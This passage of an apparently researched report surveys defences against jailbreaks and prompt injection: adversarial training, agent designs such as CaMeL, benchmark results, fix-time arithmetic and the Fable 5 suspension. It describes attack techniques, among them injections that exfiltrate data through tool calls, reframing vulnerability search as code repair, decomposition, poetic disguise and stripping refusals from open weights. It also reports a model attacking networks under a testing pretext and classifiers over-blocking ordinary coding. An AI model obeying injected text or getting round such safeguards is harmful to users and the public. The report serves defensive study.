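| Puzzle | 45% | 90% | 0% |

If the school trains its assistant against attacks written as plays, pupils do best with poems, which work 90% of the time. When the school retrains it against poems, pupils switch to puzzles. Each round of training appears to stop the latest attack completely, but after the third round, against puzzles, plays work 90% of the time again.

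The school could instead keep all three versions and choose one at random for each request. Every disguise would then work (0 + 45 + 90) / 3 = 45% of the time, and the pupils could not raise that rate by switching disguises. A pupil who could retry would still get through before long, but the school would no longer be repeating the same cycle of changes.

Keeping a population of past attackers can also help. A neural network can learn to recognise more than one disguise, so training it against all three attackers together may teach it to recognise them all. After each round, the developer can use the old attackers to check whether the defender has forgotten how to block them. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier project that used population-based training against prompt injections. In the main procedures for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, by contrast, the defender trains against the current attacker.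 Training could therefore cycle through the same attacks and defences, though this doesn't show that it did in either case.

Retaining defences against old attacks is not enough, since KataGo lost to a newly trained adversary even after nine rounds of defence. It would be useful to test language models the same way, by freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it with a generous budget. PAIR and X-Teaming adapt their prompts to the defender but do not retrain an attacking model's weights against it.

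### Repeated training of commercial products

In OpenAI's rapid response loop for its Atlas browser, the agent learns from the successful attacks of a trained attacker. This resembles joint training spread over several releases. Prioritising attacks that still succeed focuses training where the agent is weakest, but injections that no longer work should stay in the tests in case a later update makes them work again.

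Repeated training also makes old test results outdated. Like the attacks in Google's non-adaptive test of Gemini, attacks optimised before an update cannot show how well the updated model would withstand an attacker who can practise on it. A company that keeps retraining its model has to optimise the attacks again after each update, preferably with at least one attack program that was not used in the training.

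## Limiting what a successful attack can do

None of the filters, detectors and training methods described so far stops every variant. A developer can instead assume that some injection will deceive the model, and design the system so that a deceived model can do little harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this strict standard with current language models, so they deliberately give up some tasks in their designs.

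### An agent that summarises email

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a simple case in which Alice asks an agent to summarise a message. The agent looks up her account number, reads the message and shows her the summary. It can also open web pages, although this task doesn't require it. If an attacker wrote the message, hidden instructions in it may get the model to open a web address containing the account number, much as in ShadowLeak.

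The leak requires both a source (the mailbox) and a sink (the web tool), so the simplest protection is to summarise mail without web access. If the agent needs the web for other work, a monitor (an ordinary program that checks every tool call) can withdraw the web tool when the agent opens the message. The model may still try to open the address, but the monitor blocks the call. Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, because the monitor ignores the wording.

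Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence and gives a computer-checked proof that it works for any plan fixed in advance. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. For any two possible values s₁ and s₂ of Alice's private data, the real agent must satisfy this rule:

if an attacker can tell s₁ from s₂ using the real agent, some message would also let the attacker tell them apart using the imaginary one

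The rule permits disclosures that Alice intends. If she lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary request wouldn't. The rule can also be too lenient. If the agent is supposed to tell senders whether they have guessed a code correctly, an injection that reveals the whole code would satisfy the rule, because for any two possible codes, some guess would get a different answer depending on which code is the real one.

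The proof depends on several conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted message, and never restores it.
- Every tool call and every untrusted message passes through the monitor.
- Each injection causes one tool call, at a time that doesn't depend on private data or the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees only the contents and order of the calls that the monitor allows.

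A developer could easily break the last condition by accident. If the mail program loads an image from the attacker's server when it displays the summary, the request for the image can carry data out.

### When the agent has to reply

Blocking an assistant from sending messages doesn't work if it has to answer the email it reads. The developer could ask Alice to confirm each reply, but the protection depends on what she approves. If she approves only using the sending tool, an injected call can use up her approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks her own reply. If she approves the exact message, an injected call gets through only if it sends that same message. Dongol found that even this can leak a little information to an attacker who sees when the reply goes out, because an injected copy may leave earlier than the planned one.

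People also make mistakes when they review messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker could hide data in invisible characters. Checking a message through a voice assistant is even harder.

The table compares confirmation with other controls for an email agent.

| Control | What it prevents | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
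| Withdraw the sending and web tools before reading | Sending data out | Distort the summary |
| Have the user approve the exact message | Sending a different message | Hide data in the approved text |
| Fix the list of actions before reading | Adding an action | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Have a separate model without tools read the email | Direct tool calls by the model that was deceived | Corrupt its answer, or put private data in it |
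| Allow only listed web addresses | Opening the attacker's own address | Leak information through which requests go out, as in ZombieAgent |

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several of these controls. Suppose a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss.

1. A privileged model reads the request but not the calendar. It writes a short program that fetches the schedule, formats it and emails it to the boss.
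2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, but it can't use tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to new values computed from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

An attacker who writes a calendar entry can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the calendar was opened. The entry can still change the content of the email to the boss. The labels address a different danger, that private data may end up in a message to someone who shouldn't have it.

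CaMeL aims to guarantee that untrusted text can't change the program and that data can't reach a tool when the policy forbids it. Both guarantees depend on a trustworthy user request, correct labels and policies, and an interpreter that tracks data correctly. A user who pastes text from an attacker's website into the request breaks the first assumption.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness, and they describe two leaks. One occurs when private data determines whether the program changes a variable. If the program skips the change, the interpreter leaves the variable marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals something private. The other comes from a loop outside the interpreter that restarts failed programs. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of private data, and repeated runs can reveal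 the rest.

Dongol found a related leak in a model of CaMeL's normal mode. A program that chooses between two harmless messages based on private data passes the policy check, but the choice reveals the data. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to prevent this leak.

### CaMeL in tests

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's office tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the models processed 2.8 times as much input text and generated 2.7 times as much output text.

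Other researchers measured a higher cost. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on the whole benchmark. The table also includes the agent Garby and colleagues built.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks, Garby and colleagues | 1 of 240 | 67% |
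| CaMeL with policy checks, Garby and colleagues | 0 of 231 | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues' own agent | 2 of 432 | 75% |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |

Some of CaMeL's banking runs didn't finish, and the table includes only those that did. Both papers also propose rival systems, so the researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

Set-up may explain part of the difference from the original result. CaMeL writes its program before it sees what a tool returns, so the developer must first document each tool's output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest, one-time job and notes that the original tests included such documentation. The model matters too. In the tests for *MetaPermit* (2026), which also presents a competing defence, CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks but often returned raw search results instead of finishing the user's task.

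The banking results suggest that separating control from data provided most of the protection. Even without policy checks, only one attack succeeded. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the user's task gave the privileged model no reason to include the tool calls the attacker needed. The policy checks blocked the remaining attacks but also many legitimate tasks.

The separation is weaker when the user's task is to follow instructions in a document. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. With its policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a program that could carry out any tool instruction in the file, so an attacker who changed the file could choose the action.

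Garby and colleagues' agent has a computer-checked proof that its labels track data correctly, but its plan is allowed to mark some untrusted data as acceptable. Both successful attacks used this permission. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Removing the permission would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked some legitimate payments. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing it reduced the share of tasks completed from 75% to 62.5%.

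An attacker can also falsify the data a program uses without injecting any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), these attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and 49.1% against an undefended agent. CaMeL's near-perfect scores on AgentDojo therefore apply mainly to injected instructions.

AgentDojo's attacks are also static, and its tasks may be easier to plan than real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks where circumstances change partway through. Every defended agent running on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

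Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a similar defence that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model can update the list during a task, and their adaptive attack tried to make the model allow a harmful call. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under ordinary attack from 45% to 27%.

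The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the attack was one handwritten template. Disguising the harmful call as routine may also have made the agent less likely to attempt it. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds defences of this type, and their study is not peer-reviewed. A defence like CaMeL needs a test comparable to that of Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers hundreds of attempts per task.

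### What Composable Trust proves

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, claims a proven boundary between untrusted text and the power to act. The system ranks each input by the channel it arrives through. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything computed from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them:

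rank(result) = min(rank(input 1), …, rank(input n))

A monitor outside the model takes the task from the highest-ranking instruction. It allows an action only if the inputs that control it rank above a set threshold. In the email example, a message from a stranger could supply facts for a summary but couldn't authorise a payment, however official it sounded.

Shkolnikov proves that lower-ranking text can't change the chosen task or authorise an action, by checking 8,729 combinations of inputs and extending the result to longer chains with a short mathematical argument. The proof holds whatever the model does, even if its supplier trained it to cheat. But it assumes that the operator is honest, that every input gets the right rank, and that the monitor and the program that carries out actions work correctly. Untrusted text can still supply material for an action the monitor has allowed, so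 an authorised email could contain false information.

The proof doesn't cover the text of the answer. To protect that text, the system has the model rewrite each lower-ranking input without any embedded commands, then labels the result with its source. In tests on Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Some of the failures were harmless, such as a haiku in place of a summary.

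Shkolnikov also tested adaptive attacks by a different model, which had up to ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios. In the worst case, the system resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios (95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%). None of 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded. Twelve attempts would prove little without the mathematical argument, and the system's own designer ran them.

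The system appears to reduce answer quality only slightly. On 30 harmless text tasks, the share of satisfactory answers fell from 77% to 73%. The system also needs up to four model calls for one answer. Unlike AgentDojo, these tests did not measure completed tasks, so how many office tasks an agent could complete under these rules remains untested.

### When the answer is the harm

Restricting a model's actions doesn't stop it from producing harmful text. A poisoned document can lead it to write a misleading summary without any tool call, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from its aims.

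The limitation is more serious for jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and often wants only the answer. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would carry out a jailbreaker's request like any other. If a pupil gets the homework assistant to reveal an answer, the harm is done as soon as the pupil reads it. Limiting permissions still helps when a jailbroken agent needs tools to do damage, such as breaking into a computer.

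A narrow service can also restrict its answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. They also suggest removing the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so that a plea for a large discount can't influence the price quoted. A general-purpose assistant would lose most of its uses if it worked this way.

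For such an assistant, a provider can limit who gets access to the strongest capabilities. Vetting also makes monitoring easier if attackers make up a larger share of the accounts that still have access. Suppose the provider opens a dangerous capability to only 2,000 vetted accounts, two of which belong to attackers. The detector whose alarms were correct only about 9% of the time on a million accounts would then flag about two attackers and two honest users, few enough for staff to investigate properly.

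The remaining attackers would still have the full capability, and others could steal or buy a vetted account. Vetting also excludes some people with good reasons to use the model, such as students and independent researchers. The value of vetting depends on keeping the capability out of the public model. If the public model has the same knowledge but refuses to provide it, an attacker can skip the vetting and look for a jailbreak.

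Developers can also pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak of the weaker model yields less, and an honest user whose request the classifier wrongly flags still gets some help. But the stronger model still answers any request the classifier misses. Attackers can also split a task into parts that look harmless enough for the stronger model to answer, as in the experiments on decomposition attacks.

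Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects against every wording of a request, to the extent that the model lacks the knowledge. Training a model to forget what it has already learned is less reliable, because attackers can sometimes recover the material, as in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments.

Even a model trained on carefully filtered data may work out some of the missing information from general science, or find it through web search. Filtering also works poorly for skills with many legitimate uses. For example, a model that can find and repair security flaws in software has much of the knowledge an attacker needs to exploit them. Because filtering happens before training, a provider can't use it to respond quickly to a new jailbreak.

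### Openly released weights

Most of these options disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Attackers can also search for exploits without sending the developer any queries.

The developer can publish a corrected version of the model but can't make anyone install it, so a working exploit remains usable indefinitely on old copies. Filtering the training data still helps at first because the protection is in the weights, but an attacker who has the removed material can train the model on it.

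Open weights cause fewer problems for defences against prompt injection. The person running the agent usually wants to stop the attack and controls the tools, so a monitor works as well around a downloaded model as around a hosted one. The tests of Progent and Composable Trust both used open models. A company can protect its own email agent with a monitor, but that monitor has no effect on a stranger who downloads the same model to get forbidden answers.

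Developers therefore have to determine before release how much harm the model could do without any external safeguards. Testing the model's refusals isn't enough, because users can remove them. Evaluators also need to retrain the model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do.

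## From report to fix in practice

Once someone has found a new variant, the provider still has to hear about it, confirm it, choose a fix and get the fix to its users. Attackers can keep using the variant until the last of these steps is complete. The exposure window therefore has five stages:

1. Discovery lasts from the moment the variant first works until someone who wants a fix notices it.
2. Reporting ends when the finding reaches people at the provider who can act on it.
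3. Triage ends when those people have reproduced the attack and decided how urgent it is.
4. Fixing includes changing the safeguard and testing the new version.
5. Roll-out ends when the new version is running everywhere the model is.

Another stage of a fix often takes longer than the technical work. OpenAI took 81 days to repair the flaw behind ZombieAgent, although the platform that handled the report reproduced the attack in the first four. In 2025 Anthropic could retrain and evaluate a classifier within three hours, but deploying it could take days.

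Discovery is the hardest stage to measure, because an attacker who finds a variant has no reason to announce it. Once a provider learns of a variant, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives research into jailbreaks as a reason for keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. If nobody notices a variant for longer than that, the records of its first uses will be gone.

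### How often attackers have a working variant

Suppose working variants appear at random at an average rate r, and each stays open for an average time T before the provider blocks it. At any moment, the average number of open variants is r × T, and the share of time with at least one open is

1 − exp(−rT)

If one variant appears each month and stays open for 81 days, rT is about 2.7, and attackers have a working variant about 93% of the time. If the provider closes each variant in 2 days, that share falls to about 6%.

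| Average window | One variant every six months | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| 7 days | 4% | 21% | 63% |
| 30 days | 15% | 63% | 99% |
| 81 days | 36% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

The formula also gives the average fix time needed to meet a provider's target. Anthropic's May 2025 forecast allowed for highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks on at most 10% to 20% of days. If one appeared each month, Anthropic would have to fix each within about three to seven days on average.

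The model assumes that variants appear independently and at a constant rate, and that the length of one window doesn't affect the next. Windows can vary in length, since only the average matters.

Real variants often come in clusters, because one new technique gives many people the same idea. Suppose variants arrive in groups of four, three times a year, and a single fix closes each group. The average is still one variant a month, but with an 81-day window at least one is open only 49% of the time. During that time, though, attackers have four to choose from.

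Hoarding causes a larger error in the other direction. Suppose the provider closes nine out of ten variants within 2 days, but an attacker keeps the tenth secret for a year. The average window is then 38 days, and with one variant a month, at least one is open about 72% of the time. A provider that counted only the nine it knew about would estimate 6%. Only the people who have the secret variant can use it, which limits the number of attackers but not how dangerous they are.

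The rate at which new variants appear and the time each one stays open can depend on each other. A narrow fix is quick to make but easy to get around. If a narrow fix takes one day and a new variant appears every two days on average, at least one variant is open 39% of the time. If a broader fix takes ten days but new variants appear only once a month, at least one is open 28% of the time. The slower fix is better in this example, so a provider that measures only its response time could choose the wrong one.

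### A safety case that depends on response time

How much a working variant of an exploit matters depends on what attackers can do before the developer blocks it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. This one covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would have to work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

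The developer first pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates how much that delay would slow down a novice:

p_safe(n/Q + E(n)) = p_open(n/Q)

Here n is the number of requests the model has answered, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(n) is the time needed to get n requests past the safeguards. The two functions p give the novice's chance of success after a certain time, with and without safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers at 3 a day, and getting the requests past the safeguards takes an extra 40 days. The novice then needs 60 days to reach the chance of success they would have had on day 20 without safeguards, and many novices will have given up by then.

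The total risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long novices persist. The developer compares this risk with the risk if the model did not exist, since some novices might succeed without it.

A universal jailbreak that anyone can use reduces E(n) to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times by making the safeguards fail suddenly partway through a deployment. The risk rose quickly after the failure and eventually levelled off. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of noticing the problem, if necessary by restricting access to the model. If it notices within two months, it can therefore fix the deployment before the risk crosses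 the limit.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt harm. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would leave the developer less time to respond.

The hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Testing this is difficult because skilled testers may find jailbreaks only rarely, leaving little to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers, so that one discovery provides several tests. They also run the patching process after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Experts in the example judge that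 a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, but without the three-request limit, a tester who found a jailbreak could collect all the answers before the first patch.

The argument works for harms that take weeks of help to cause. Clymer and colleagues say it is difficult to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave these faster harms as an open problem. Cyberattacks can be among them, since a single answer might reveal a serious flaw in widely used software.

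### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public, with classifiers meant to block access to the most dangerous abilities.

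Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past these safeguards. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes their method. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked to do that instead. The researchers then worked partly by hand to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

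A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Similarly, a pupil could give the homework assistant a page of wrong answers and ask for corrections. The school would struggle to block this because correcting mistakes is part of what the assistant is for.

The table combines Anthropic's dates with the account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

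| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls US officials about its findings; at least five other companies also call by the next morning |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
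| 12 June, about 5.30 p.m. | The White House sends Anthropic a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

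The exposure window for Fable 5 lasted less than four days, from release to withdrawal. The model was then unavailable for 19 days, including to honest users. Public accounts don't show how Anthropic spent the first few days. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first, while Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when Amazon first made contact.

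During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

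The 99% figure applies to the technique Amazon reported. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against an attacker who knows about it and looks for another wording. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

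Anthropic regards the bypass as minor. It says several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws in the code. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in the conclusion, because the order had taken its newest products off the market. Its first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only the identification of a few minor, previously known flaws.

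Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic gave her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. She considers the requests ordinary defensive work and argues that any attempt to block them would make the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter in which they asked the government to lift the controls and pointed out that other models could review code in much the same way. But Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatures are evidence of what defenders need from such models rather than of what Amazon found.

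The government's reasons are known mainly through unnamed sources, who told Axios that Amazon had gained access to parts of Mythos's abilities that threatened national security. One said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote publicly that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release.

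Politics may have played a part too. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had angered the administration, which saw her as a political opponent.

Anthropic's comparison supports its claim about the flaws Amazon reported. If weaker models can find them, Fable 5 gave the researchers little they couldn't have got elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same request could have made Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss. Testing the request on code with flaws that are much harder to find would help answer this, but none of these accounts describes such a test. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the bypass as minor at most, but acknowledges that Techzine has few of the details.

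Anthropic considers it harmless to repair simple or already identified flaws, and low-risk to find flaws that other tools can also find. It wants Fable 5 to refuse requests involving flaws that no other widely available model can find. A request to fix a program could fall into any of these categories, depending on what is wrong with the program, and the classifier may be unable to tell which before the main model has done the work. Anthropic did block the technique, which Moussouris had said could not meaningfully be fixed, but the block caused the problems for ordinary programmers that she had predicted.

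### Other claims about Fable 5

In addition to Amazon's finding, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek. He published screenshots as evidence. Anthropic replied that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

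Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. A screenshot can show that a model discussed a forbidden subject without showing that the answer would help an attacker more than a textbook would. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expects someone eventually will.

By November 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1, including falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, its cautious classifiers now block fewer legitimate requests without helping attackers. Testing the robustness claim requires new attacks on Fable 5.2.

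The company is also trying to make its monitoring more acceptable to customers who don't want it to keep their data. A system in private testing runs automated checks on conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

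- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if attackers could combine it with another open jailbreak.

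Suppose a researcher finds a wording that makes a model locate a certain type of flaw in websites. The wording works on many sites and needs only one prompt. The table gives ratings for this hypothetical finding in three situations.

| Axis | Free scanners find the same flaws | No other tool finds them, and the wording is secret | No other tool finds them, and the wording is public |
|---|---|---|---|
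| Capability gain | 0 | 4, if the consequences could be severe | 4, if the consequences could be severe |
| Breadth | Not needed | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | High | High |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 | Highest score |
| Result | CJS-0 | A provisional level based on the sum | A higher sum, and possibly a higher level |

The researcher uses the same wording on the same model in all three cases. Publishing the wording makes the finding more serious, but it drops to CJS-0 if someone releases a free tool that does the same job. Anthropic's example of the second effect is Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

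Measuring against available tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it may create a loophole. If several companies' models can all find the same dangerous flaws, each company can point to the others and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers would be worse off if every company fixed its own.

A technique's score also depends on who judges the capability gain. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique added little or nothing to what attackers already had, which would make it CJS-0 or close. An official who believed that it exposed abilities unique to Mythos would give it a much higher score. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed evidence to settle the question. Techzine sees the framework as part of an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry.

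Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The team should shorten the reporting and triage stages of the exposure window, and the preliminary protections can limit the damage while the company works on a full fix, but both measures depend on someone reporting the jailbreak.

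### Bounties, hoarding and disclosure

People who discover a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it. According to The Indian Express, some keep it so that they can use it before companies close the loophole.

A bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays for reported jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. Buying a jailbreak gives the developer an example from which to build a fix, though the seller can still sell other copies. The payment has to compete with what the jailbreak is worth to its owner. A researcher who wants money and recognition may accept it, but a group using the jailbreak for espionage probably won't.

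In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. They want AI developers to adopt the kind of disclosure system that has existed in computer security for decades. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for jailbreaks, so he knows the problem first-hand and also has a stake in how companies treat researchers who do this work.

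The same jailbreak may work on many companies' models. The Indian Express reports that Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. Reporting such a jailbreak to only one company leaves the others exposed, and that company's fix may prompt attackers to try the technique elsewhere.

A report also doesn't guarantee a fix. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. Weeks after LayerX told Anthropic, the loophole was still open. Closing it might have stopped some attackers but would have prevented companies from using Claude to test their own networks. LayerX's chief executive predicts that a growing number of attacks will force AI companies to reconsider such choices, though LayerX sells security products and would benefit if customers agreed with him.

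Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline and then publish, which puts pressure on slow companies. This is riskier for jailbreaks because a patched jailbreak may still give attackers a good starting point, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. The KataGo adversaries, for example, recovered after further training. Researchers could instead publish the type of technique and the dates of the report and the fix, so that outsiders could judge the company's response without getting a prompt to alter.

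The Fable 5 case adds another risk for people who report jailbreaks. After Amazon shared its findings with the government, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all users within about a day. Some researchers may conclude that officials take reports seriously, but others may hesitate to report a minor finding if it could lead to an export ban. Badly written rules can also obstruct disclosure directly. Moussouris recalls that a 2013 international agreement controlled "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered sharing information about security flaws. She was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

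Anthropic has promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the relevant government offices and share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested the Fable 5 safeguards, but Anthropic's post gives only the center's overall verdict, without figures. Detailed results would let outsiders see which attacks the testers tried and how often the new classifier stopped them.

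### What real attackers do after a block

Most of the evidence on how attackers adapt comes from researchers, who search for variants and write down what they try. The record for criminals and spies is much less complete, and usually comes from the companies that catch them.

Chinese state-sponsored hackers divided a campaign against thirty targets into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear from the article whether the group returned with new accounts after Anthropic intervened or, if the group did, what it changed.

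Some people break Anthropic's rules by collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train other models, which can copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic calls this illicit distillation and has reported that its countermeasures cut the amount of data these people collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. This result is more realistic than a laboratory test because it involved real rule-breakers. But it doesn't show how well the countermeasures will work once those people have had time to change their methods.

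An attacker whose exploit stops working can also switch to a different model, an option that tests on a single model don't cover. The Indian Express reports that a method called Heretic can remove an open model's trained refusals with very little effort. The head of an AI security company told the newspaper that a task that was very complicated a year earlier could now be done from a phone.

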